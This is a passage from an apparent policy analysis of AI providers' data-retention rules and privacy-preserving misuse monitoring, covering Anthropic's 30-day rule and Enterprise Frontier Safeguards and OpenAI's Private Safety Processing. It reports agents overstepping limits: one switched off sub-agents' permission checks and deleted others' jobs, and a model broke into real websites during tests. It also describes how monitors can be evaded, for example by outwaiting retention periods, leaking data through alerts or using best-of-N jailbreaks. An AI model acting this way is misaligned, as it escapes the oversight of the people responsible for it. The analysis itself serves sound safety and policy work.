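| **Toward deletion** | | |
| GDPR | Companies handling personal data in the EU | Keep identifiable data no longer than its purpose requires |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | A contract with the supplier, which must return or destroy patient data at the end if feasible |
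| FTC Safeguards Rule | Many US financial companies other than banks | Dispose of customer information within two years of last using it, with exceptions |
| **Toward keeping** | | |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Online service providers | Report apparent cases and preserve the reported content for a year |
| EU AI Act | Providers and business users of high-risk AI systems | Keep automatic logs for at least six months |
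| US securities rules | Brokers and dealers | Keep business communications for at least three years |

None of the deletion rules in the table requires zero retention. A hospital can let a supplier store patient data under the right contract, but it then has to trust one more company with records it is responsible for. Lawyers also worry that storing a client's secrets with a supplier could lead to a dispute over whether those secrets are still confidential.

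The duties to keep records are also limited. The logs required by the AI Act must record events that help people trace what a system did, but not necessarily the full text of every conversation. The securities rules apply to the broker, which can store its own copy while the model provider deletes its copy. A provider can often satisfy both kinds of rule by keeping a small amount of specified data for a fixed time and deleting the rest. This is harder when a chat is both a patient's record and possible evidence of a crime.

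### How recording changes what people ask

People who expect to be recorded may stop asking about sensitive subjects. Much of the evidence comes from studies of web use before chatbots became popular. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Marthews and Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government.

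Both studies compare behaviour before and after a news event, so other events could explain part of the change. Government surveillance is also more frightening than a company's abuse log, so the size of the effect on chatbot users could be quite different.

Even a modest drop in disclosure could mislead a provider. If a fifth of the ChatGPT users who reveal suicidal plans stopped mentioning them because they learned that OpenAI analyses chats, the company's estimate of the share of weekly users with such plans would fall from 0.15 to 0.12 percent. OpenAI might then think its users were doing better.

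The exposed chats show that many people still tell chatbots about their health, their crimes and their passwords, but not how many others kept quiet. Some people may also move their most private questions to temporary chats or refuse to let OpenAI train on their conversations. OpenAI's deployment simulations left out both kinds of conversation, so their forecasts may be least reliable for the subjects people most want to keep private.

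## What a provider loses when it keeps nothing

A provider that keeps nothing has no stored chats to leak or hand to a court. It can still block a dangerous request, because a safety classifier reads the text before the provider discards it. But its staff can never reread a conversation, even after they learn that the classifier missed something. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this loss was too great for its most capable models, and began requiring 30 days of retention even from customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Some of those customers held back from using the models, and by September Anthropic had softened the rule. Anthropic has explained why it wants the records, but does not appear to have published figures on how much misuse they help it catch.

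### Which functions survive

Under a strict form of ZDR, a provider discards all text after answering and keeps only metadata and classifier scores. It can then do some of its work as before, some of it less well and some not at all:

| Function | With no stored text |
|---|---|
| **Survives** | |
| Blocking a single request | The classifier reads the request before the provider discards it |
| Monitoring one session | Works where the customer's software resends the whole conversation each time |
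| Banning an account that keeps triggering a classifier | The scores are enough |
| **Weakens** | |
| Linking one user's requests | Possible only through metadata and scores |
| Measuring a known harm | A model can label each exchange as it passes, but nobody can check the labels afterwards |
| Comparing two classifiers | Both can score live requests, but nobody can read the cases where they disagree |
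| Investigating an attack | Staff can see its timing and volume, but not its targets |
| **Ends** | |
| Searching past records for a newly discovered attack | Nothing to search |
| Diagnosing a false positive | Impossible unless the customer sends in the text |
| Replaying conversations with an unreleased model | Nothing to replay |
| Training on conversations | Nothing to train on |

These losses apply only to traffic from customers who have zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI can still replay consumers' ChatGPT conversations regardless of what it promises businesses, and its published forecasts never used API traffic.

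Ending ZDR would give providers little new training data, because most business terms rule out training by default. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude in Copilot, says Anthropic does not train its models on the records it keeps under the 30-day rule. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also will not train its classifiers on records that customers store themselves under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The dispute over business data is therefore mostly about whether providers can link requests, investigate attacks, search past records and diagnose false positives.

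How easily a provider can find false positives under zero data retention (ZDR) depends on the exceptions it makes. Anthropic may keep flagged text even under ZDR, so its reviewers can often read a request that a classifier flagged by mistake. OpenAI does not normally let its staff read ZDR customers' text, so it would have to wait for a customer to complain and send in the request. A drug company whose secret project set off a classifier may prefer to switch to another model rather than share the request.

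Anthropic's exception does not cover text that no classifier flagged, so it is no help in searching for a newly discovered kind of misuse.

### Going back to old conversations

A failure at Anthropic shows how useful old conversation text can be. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors hold and rate conversations with Claude. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of flags, so Anthropic had no classifier scores to consult.

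But Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people attacked the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served either a harmful or a harmless purpose. This result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 could recognize dangerous conversations.

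If a provider keeps the text, it can recompute any scores it loses. For ZDR customers, providers keep the scores and delete the text, which they cannot recover from the scores. Keeping text only briefly also limits what a provider can check later. If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' transcripts after 30 days, it could have checked only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges, assuming steady traffic.

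In another incident, Anthropic had no record at all because it did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report of the same name, notes that Anthropic learned of these agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this.

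A provider can keep records and still fail to look at them. In April 2026 a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real computer system during a test. Anthropic had the transcript but did not notice the breach for about three months. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Greg Casar pointed out that Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He writes that Claude had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of such tests and broke into real websites in three of them.

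All three incidents involved Anthropic's contractors, staff or tests, and ZDR agreements don't cover those records. But the incidents still show how long a serious failure can go unnoticed. If a customer's agent had broken into a system in April and nobody had looked until late July, a 30-day retention rule would not have preserved the transcript.

### The customers a provider cannot see

Providers that keep only some of their traffic also have trouble measuring how often their models misbehave. Let $v$ be the share of traffic that the provider can read, $r_v$ the rate of misbehaviour it finds there, and $r_h$ the unknown rate in the hidden traffic. The overall rate is

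$$R = v\,r_v + (1-v)\,r_h$$

Suppose the provider can read 80 percent of its traffic and finds misbehaviour in 0.1 percent of that portion. If the traffic it can't read contains no misbehaviour, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 percent. If all of the unread traffic contains misbehaviour, the overall rate is 20.08 percent.

The higher figure is implausible, but the provider cannot rule it out from the visible traffic. The gap between the two limits always equals the hidden share, here 20 percentage points, so reading more of the visible conversations does not narrow it. Even if the provider could read 99 percent of its traffic, the upper limit would be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the rate it had measured.

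To get a useful estimate, the provider has to assume something about the conversations it cannot read:

| Assumption about the hidden 20 percent | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% to 20.08% |
| Its rate is at most five times the visible rate | 0.08% to 0.18% |
| A classifier flags 0.3% of it and catches at least half of the misbehaviour | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| Its rate is no higher than the visible rate | 0.08% to 0.10% |
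| Its rate equals the visible rate | 0.10% |

The last assumption isn't reasonable, because providers don't assign ZDR at random. Businesses have to apply for it, so ZDR customers differ from everyone else in important ways.

Deliberate misuse is probably less common in the traffic a provider doesn't keep than in the traffic it does. A bank that has signed a contract and passed a review is less likely to be planning a crime than someone with a new free account. But hackers also use stolen API keys, and a vetted company's key may be especially attractive to them if the provider can't look back at what it was used for.

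The rate at which agents exceed their instructions could easily be higher in the hidden traffic, because businesses give agents long tasks and access to real systems. The provider can partly correct for such differences. Suppose agents account for half of the visible traffic and misbehave in 0.16 percent of requests, compared with 0.04 percent for ordinary chats. If metadata show that agents account for 90 percent of the hidden traffic, the provider can estimate a hidden rate of 0.148 percent and an overall rate of about 0.11 percent. The estimate still assumes that an agent in a hospital with ZDR behaves like an agent in a company without it.

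Classifier scores, which Anthropic keeps even under ZDR, help more than any assumption about who the customers are. In the third row of the table, the classifier flags 0.3 percent of hidden requests and catches at least half of the misbehaviour, so at most 0.6 percent of hidden requests involve misbehaviour. That cuts the upper limit on the overall rate from 20.08 to 0.20 percent. However, the provider has to estimate the classifier's recall on text it can read and assume that the estimate holds for text it cannot. A classifier that scores one request at a time may also have a recall close to zero for misuse that no single request reveals.

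A random sample would be better still. If ZDR customers let the provider check 30,000 randomly chosen requests and it found no misbehaviour, it could be 95 percent confident that the rate across their traffic was below 0.01 percent. But the provider would need permission from nearly all ZDR customers, since those who refused might have the most unusual traffic.

Missing data also makes it harder to tell whether a new model is an improvement. If the visible rate fell from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the possible range for the overall rate would shift only from 0.08–20.08 percent to 0.04–20.04 percent. The new model is probably better for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers too, but the provider would be inferring this from other people's conversations.

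### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule followed an internal Anthropic report on how the company could improve its safeguards by changing its retention policies. Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on March 29, 2026. Anthropic had promised to announce within six weeks whether it would set a public goal on the subject. On May 5 it decided against one but announced "a major project" to improve retention for certain future models.

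The rule took effect on June 9, when the company released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected businesses with ZDR, including those that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Direct customers could turn on retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. In GitHub Copilot, organizations had to switch on Fable 5 before using it, and by doing so they acknowledged the retention requirement. The older Claude models stayed under ZDR.

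Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 0.92$$

This example does little to justify storing text for a month. Software can send 500 prompts within hours, and if the classifier flags many of the failed attempts, the number of flags alone will make the account stand out.

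The company's other examples, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, are better reasons to keep text. A careful attacker may go weeks without triggering a classifier, and once investigators find the attack, they need the text to identify its victims. In the simulated tests of Magnet, looking across sessions raised the share of misuse caught from 45 to 75 percent.

Anthropic also expected the records to help it reduce false positives, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. This reason applies most directly to zero-data-retention customers, who probably employ many of the biologists whose work resembles misuse.

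Anthropic gave a further argument for the rule in its August risk report. Attackers had taken over customers' accounts or API keys and used them against those customers, and Anthropic said it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This may be the most direct public evidence for the rule, and it gives customers a self-interested reason to accept it. But Anthropic did not say exactly how many attacks it caught this way, or whether it needed an hour of records to catch them or a month.

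In the same report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that Anthropic also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A company does not normally take such risks voluntarily, so Anthropic very likely believed that the records were valuable, though its willingness to take the risks does not show how valuable they are.

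### The customers who held back

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 the day after the model's release. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft's lawyers were still studying the retention terms and were worried about customer data and confidential information. Microsoft was selling access to the model through GitHub and its Foundry cloud service, so it was in effect offering customers terms it had not yet accepted for its own staff.

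The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, and its verified scores depend on questions that developers have not seen. It therefore requires a ZDR agreement with every provider whose models it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5 and two later versions, but not the retention terms for those tests.

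The ARC-AGI tests measure ability rather than safety, but anyone with a private safety test would face the same choice. If a provider keeps the questions, its staff may eventually see them, or they may end up in its training data, even if it promises otherwise. A rule that requires keeping data to make a model safer can therefore make independent testing harder.

Regulated companies mostly accepted the security argument. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they could not use the models because Anthropic would become another supplier that held their data. They would have had to notify their customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Some also operate under rules about who may read legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were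 not among the people permitted.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number, so it is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. The rule could not improve the monitoring of customers who stayed away or kept using older Claude models under ZDR. If the most cautious companies did either, the extra records came disproportionately from customers who cared less about secrecy.

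### The September retreat

On August 19, OpenAI said it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models, and previewed Private Safety Processing. The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. But OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions.

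A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic confirmed the plan in September and named the system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic had spent months designing the system with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's announcement probably did not cause the change, although it may have made Anthropic more eager to talk about it.

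Anthropic gave up custody of the records but did not shorten the retention period. The early version of its system, released on November 23, still requires customers to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, as Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic now calls this arrangement "EFS ZDR" and the older one "Legacy ZDR".

Until they can move to the new system, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and its successors with ordinary ZDR. Anthropic limits this exemption to a business's own internal applications, except where it has agreed terms with the makers of certain products built on Claude. It still runs its real-time classifiers on the traffic, and it can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

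This exemption is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in August that retention was "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks. If it were essential for every customer, Anthropic probably would not have gone without it for months on the models that had prompted the rule. The company may have concluded that vetted businesses, using the models internally and behind real-time classifiers, posed a tolerable risk for a short time. That would be a sensible judgment, but it suggests that the need for retention depends on the customer as well as on the model's capabilities. The main weakness in this reasoning is that someone who steals a vetted company's key has not been vetted.

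### Why 30 days?

Anthropic has not publicly justified 30 days as the right retention period. In September it wrote that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", which, as Help Net Security pointed out, does not justify any particular number. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in August that anomalies are much easier to detect over "hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. Taken literally, that would support keeping data for perhaps a week.

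Investigators may need a longer period than the monitor does. Suppose a campaign lasts $L$ days, the provider discovers it on the last day, and it deletes text after $T$ days. The share of the campaign that investigators can still read is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T}{L}\right)$$

Anthropic disclosed one campaign that ran for a month on stolen API keys. Keeping text for 30 days would preserve essentially all of that campaign, and keeping it for seven days would preserve about 23 percent. For the three-month effort to copy Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, 30 days would preserve about 33 percent and seven days about 8 percent. Keeping text for 90 days would preserve nearly all of both campaigns. These cases are a reason to keep text for a month rather than a week, but they do not show that 30 days is the right period, and a provider that noticed campaigns sooner could keep text for less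 time.

Anthropic may have chosen 30 days simply because it was already the usual period for API logs. A familiar period is easier to put into contracts and software. That is a reasonable basis for a policy, but it isn't evidence about how long attacks last.

### What happened when search engines kept less

Search engines have tried shorter retention on a large scale. Around 2010, under pressure from regulators, Yahoo and Microsoft changed how long they kept search logs before removing identifying details. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) used what people did after searching to judge whether searches became less accurate, and found little evidence that shorter retention had made a difference.

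Later research shows that data can still matter a great deal for some searches. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of data it could use. Differences in quality came mainly from less popular searches. Schaefer and Sapi studied Yahoo's logs and found that results improved as the engine received more searches for the same term, and improved faster when it had longer histories of the people searching.

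These findings are compatible. Thousands of people search for a popular term every day, so a few months of logs contain plenty of examples. A rare search may appear only a few times a year, so a search engine that discards old logs loses much of its data on that search.

Chiou and Tucker's result applies fairly well to training AI models. Meta's chat characters also improved more when the company trained on recent prompts, which suggests that a provider can delete old conversations without losing much. The result applies much less well to catching misuse, which is rarer than almost any search and often can be recognized only from one person's history. Attackers, unlike people searching for a restaurant, also have a reason to disguise what they are doing, and one who knows the retention period can wait for it to pass. The search engines also still kept their logs for months, so their experience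 is little evidence of what happens when a provider keeps nothing.

Camera networks may offer a closer comparison, since police use them to look back after a crime. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police, according to The Next Web. If police forces publish how many cases they solve before and after the change, the figures could show how much investigators lose without older records. The comparison is imperfect because a camera records everyone who passes, whereas a model provider can limit retention to certain customers or models.

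### The missing comparison

No AI provider appears to have published a comparison of misuse outcomes with and without data retention. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report comes closest, though it wasn't designed to make that comparison. In the cases it covers, attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic (2026) found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, the models covered by the 30-day retention rule.

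The rule can't be credited with this. Fable and Mythos also have extra safeguards that greatly reduce their usefulness for cyberattacks, and Mythos is available only to approved partners. Fable had been out for less than three months when the period the report covers ended in August. Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds, so a rule that improved detection would tend to raise that number.

A provider could measure the benefit of retention without ending it for any customer. It could run its monitor twice on the same stored traffic, once with each customer's earlier requests and once without them, and have reviewers check everything either run flagged. The cases caught only in the first run would show how much the history helped. Repeating this with 1, 7, 14 and 30 days of history would show where additional days stopped helping. The test would miss attacks that neither run flagged,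 and its results might not apply to customers whose data the provider cannot read. But Anthropic already has the records it would need, and its customers would learn more from even rough results than from the word "several".

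## Monitoring without the provider holding the data

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer business customers a system that looks for misuse across many requests while keeping the text away from the provider's staff. Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing (PSP) in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). With either system, somebody still stores the conversations and software scans them. The main change is that the customer controls the records and has to check whether an alert is correct.

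### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

When a company sends Claude a request under EFS, the usual classifiers check it and the model answers. The system then writes an encrypted record of the exchange to storage that the company rents from Amazon or Google, and deletes its own temporary copy. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer. The company holds the encryption keys and must keep these records for 30 days. It pays its cloud provider for the storage, but Anthropic charges nothing for EFS itself.

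Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the stored records. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz about occasional 15-minute scans. The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

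If the software flags any transcripts, it creates a Safety Case. The case contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of the text (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). The customer's security team has seven days to review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets an alert too, but its staff cannot open the conversations, and the company does not use them for training. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud company runs the monitoring software, and its staff cannot read the conversations either.

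Exame reports that EFS stores the records in a protected format that the customer's own staff cannot read directly, so it is unclear how the security team reads a flagged transcript. The team may have to look up the ID in the company's other logs, or get the text through some controlled process. If the records contain Claude's full reasoning, Anthropic has a reason to protect the format, since it already hides that reasoning from users to make the model harder to copy. But a customer with no other log might then be held responsible for a conversation it could not read.

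The beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the standard way for software to use Claude. Like ordinary zero data retention, it excludes features that have to store data, such as file uploads and batch jobs. It also excludes workspaces set up for American health data, although healthcare companies were among the customers who helped design the beta. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's original 30-day rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models.

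### How Private Safety Processing differs

Under OpenAI's system, a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the text on infrastructure it controls. When OpenAI previewed the system in August, it was also developing a version in which OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, OpenAI's software reads related interactions together.

The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, so it could penalize a customer before any of its staff had read what the customer wrote. A customer who disagrees can check its own records and choose whether to show OpenAI the text.

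OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but does not appear to have published it. Without it, outsiders can't tell how the system decides which interactions are related, how long customers must keep them or how often the alerts are wrong. As The Next Web pointed out in August, they also can't check OpenAI's central promise that its staff never see the text.

| | EFS | PSP | Private inference (early test) |
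|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's (in development in August) | Isolated hardware, while the model runs |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer | Normally the isolated hardware |
| What reads the text | Monitoring software run by Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's monitoring software | The model and any classifiers that run beside it |
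| What the provider learns | An alert and metadata | Category and severity | Metadata, plus any alerts from PSP |
| Who investigates | Customer, which reports back within seven days | Customer, though OpenAI decides on penalties | As under PSP |

### Hiding the text while the model works

EFS and PSP protect text after the model has answered. But the model needs a readable prompt to produce an answer, so the text is briefly exposed on the provider's machines. OpenAI is trying to prevent this exposure with private inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of customers. The next day, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers, a launch date or a price. Apple, Google and Meta already run similar services, according to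 *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

These services use confidential computing, in which a chip isolates part of a machine's memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The customer also needs to know what software is running there. Remote attestation provides evidence of this, typically in three steps. First, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded:

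$$h = H(\text{software})$$

The function $H$ turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. Next, the chip signs $h$ together with a new public encryption key. The chip's signing key comes with a certificate from the manufacturer. The customer's software then checks the signature, compares $h$ with a list of codes for approved versions, and encrypts the prompt with the new public key so that only the isolated software can decrypt it.

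Attestation identifies the program that is running, but doesn't show that the program is safe. A monitor that copied whole prompts into its alerts would pass attestation if its hash were on the approved list. Someone independent therefore has to inspect the code after every update, as well as before it is first approved. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the challenges. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone with physical access to a server may be able to attack the chip.

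Abuse monitoring is a deliberate opening in the isolation, because the alert has to get out. The provider can keep the opening narrow. If an alert could name one of 20 categories and one of five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible alerts. One alert could then carry at most

$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

which is less than two random letters of the alphabet. But a faulty or dishonest monitor could spell out a message over many alerts, and 1,000 of them could carry about 140 words of plain text. A customer who wanted protection against this would need a limit on how many alerts the monitor could send, as well as on what each could contain. The alerts' timing could leak information too.

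### What the customer's key controls

OpenAI already sells a system called Enterprise Key Management, which shows what a customer-held key can and can't do, though PSP's arrangements may differ. OpenAI encrypts the customer's data with a data key, then has the customer's key system encrypt the data key with a master key. OpenAI stores only the encrypted data key. To read the data, OpenAI's software sends the encrypted key to the customer's system, which sends back the decrypted key.

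OpenAI never sees the master key, but its software can read the text whenever the customer's system approves the request. Monitoring works only if the customer's system routinely approves these requests. The key still protects the data if someone steals only the stored files.

The customer can also cut off access by revoking the master key. OpenAI keeps data keys in memory to avoid requesting them every time, so revocation isn't immediate, but it typically takes effect within an hour, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*. For the same reason, the customer's log shows far fewer key requests than messages. The log could show that OpenAI had been decrypting data, but probably not which conversations the software had read.

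If the customer permanently revokes the key, nobody can recover the stored text. This protects the text from an intruder at the provider, but a company under suspicion could also revoke the key to destroy evidence. If EFS or PSP handles keys in a similar way, the provider would at least notice that its scans had stopped working and could suspend the account.

### Publishing totals without exposing anyone

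A provider can also use private monitoring to count something, such as how many people confide suicidal plans to its model. Clio hides individuals by discarding small groups, which gives no mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy does. It covers a procedure $M$ that adds random noise to its results. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $S$, it requires

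$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the result, and smaller values give more privacy. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a colleague is among the people counted. The published total can raise that estimate to at most 73 percent when $\varepsilon = 1$, and to at most about 52.5 percent when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

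For a simple count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a 95 percent chance of being no larger than

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

If 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning and $\varepsilon = 1$, the published figure will probably be between 1,497 and 1,503. That error is much smaller than the error of the classifier that does the counting. But if only four users show signs of some rarer harm, the figure will probably be between 1 and 7, which is nearly useless.

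The totals become less accurate when a provider publishes many of them. If one person could appear in 50 totals and the provider wanted an overall $\varepsilon$ of 1, the simplest approach would give each total an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, and each could be wrong by 150. Business data can need even more noise, because a customer may want to hide the whole company's activity rather than one employee's. If a company can add up to 10,000 people to a count, the noise has to be 10,000 times as large as for one person, and a count with $\varepsilon = 1$ could be wrong by 30,000.

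Someone also has to hold the true total before adding the noise. If customers trust nobody with that total, each can randomize its own answer before sending it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 companies have had a case of misuse, and each company reports truthfully with 75 percent probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. This gives every company an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.1. The provider can correct for the false answers on average, but the typical error in its estimate is about 27 companies, too large to reveal the 10 with misuse. If secure hardware collected the true answers and added noise once to the total, the typical error at the same $\varepsilon$ would be just over one company.

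Differential privacy can't produce the alerts themselves, because an alert has to identify one account and differential privacy ensures that no result depends much on any one account.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

EFS sends its cases to the customer's security team, which works well if the person responsible for the misuse is an employee in another department. A large bank, for example, already monitors its staff for fraud, and its investigators know who should be doing what. At a small company, the person who receives the case could be the one responsible for the misuse.

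Anthropic has some protection against this because it also gets an alert and can see if nobody responds within seven days. But it can't verify the response. If the customer says that a flagged attack was an authorized test of its own systems, Anthropic has only the category of harm, some metadata and the customer's word. It could require the transcripts as a condition of keeping the account open, but that would bring back the human review that EFS customers signed up to avoid. Restricting EFS to eligible businesses reduces the risk but does not remove it.

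Seven days is also a long time to wait for a response. The espionage group that Anthropic found in September 2025 sent several requests per second at its peak, so it could have done a lot of damage before a customer reviewed the case. The provider still needs real-time classifiers, and after a serious alert it may have to suspend access before it knows whether the alert is correct.

The design works better when credentials are stolen, because the customer is a victim and wants to catch the thief. The customer can check which employee's key made the requests and whether that employee was at work. An intruder who also controls the customer's cloud account might delete the records or read the Safety Cases, but Anthropic's copy of the alert is outside that account, so someone can still notice.

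### Attacks spread across several customers

An attacker may use keys from several companies, as some of the hackers in Anthropic's September report did. Each company's storage then contains only part of the attack. Anthropic says effective detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts", but it has not said whether EFS can compare text stored by different customers. If EFS can't, the provider can compare only alerts and metadata, which helps only if each part was suspicious enough to raise an alert.

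Records derived from the text, rather than the text itself, could fill some of this gap. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. Each customer's monitor could send the provider a list of attack components like Magnet's, or a hash of any instruction that appears in thousands of requests. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request when it copied Claude, so the hashes would have matched across all its accounts.

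A hash matches only exact copies. An embedding, the list of numbers that Clio uses to group similar conversations, could also match rewritten text, but it reveals more about the text's content. Secure hardware could compare the full text from several customers and release only an alert, but those customers would have to let their text leave their own accounts, which many of them objected to.

### False alarms and appeals

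Neither company has published a false-alarm rate for its system. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* pointed out in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. The rate now matters to customers because they review the flagged cases. Suppose 20,000 people at a company use Claude, two of them misuse it, and each month the monitor flags those two and 1 percent of everyone else. The security team would get about 202 cases a month, or roughly ten every working day, and 99 percent of them would be false alarms.

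Anthropic could use customers' verdicts to estimate what share of its alerts are correct. The estimate would be too low if customers dismissed real cases to protect their employees or save time. Even if the verdicts were honest, Anthropic would learn little from them about how to fix the monitor, since it can't see what triggered the alerts. A drug company could explain that the monitor keeps mistaking its vaccine research for weapons work, but Anthropic would probably need examples to correct the mistake, and the company would have to volunteer them.

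Similarly, a customer that thinks OpenAI has wrongly restricted its account can either share the conversation when it appeals or try to make its case without it. Customers with the most sensitive text will find it hardest to clear themselves. A second model running on secure hardware could reread the conversation along with the customer's explanation, with only a verdict released. But the second model might well make the same mistakes as the first.

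### What these systems bring back

For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), EFS and PSP restore much of a provider's ability to connect requests over time, and could restore some of its ability to search past records. If investigators discovered a new kind of attack, the provider could write a detector and have the monitoring software run it on records from the previous 30 days. Investigators could not browse the text for clues, so the search would work only for attacks that software could recognize.

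If the provider doesn't hold the data, the customer has to investigate misuse. That is probably an improvement when the customer is the victim, because its staff know their own systems. But when someone has used the customer's account to attack others, the provider would have to rely on the customer to read the transcripts, identify the victims and pass on their names. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified some of the affected organizations itself.

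Neither system changes the rules on training. Anthropic uses EFS records only for automated safety monitoring, so it can't replay them with an unreleased model either.

Private replays are technically possible, though. A forecast from deployment simulation needs only two numbers, the count of bad answers $K$ and the total number of answers $N$. An unreleased model could respond to a customer's old conversations inside secure hardware, where a grader would check its answers, and only the two numbers would have to leave the hardware. The same hardware could protect the model from theft.

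Differential privacy would add little error to such a forecast. Suppose a developer replays one message from each of 200,000 users and expects 20 bad answers. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 4.5. Adding privacy noise with $\varepsilon = 1$ would raise it by 5 percent, to about 4.7. The developer still could not read the bad answers, so it might learn that a known problem had become more common without learning why. It would also struggle to discover problems like calculator hacking, which nobody had told the grader to look for.

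### Should this count as zero retention?

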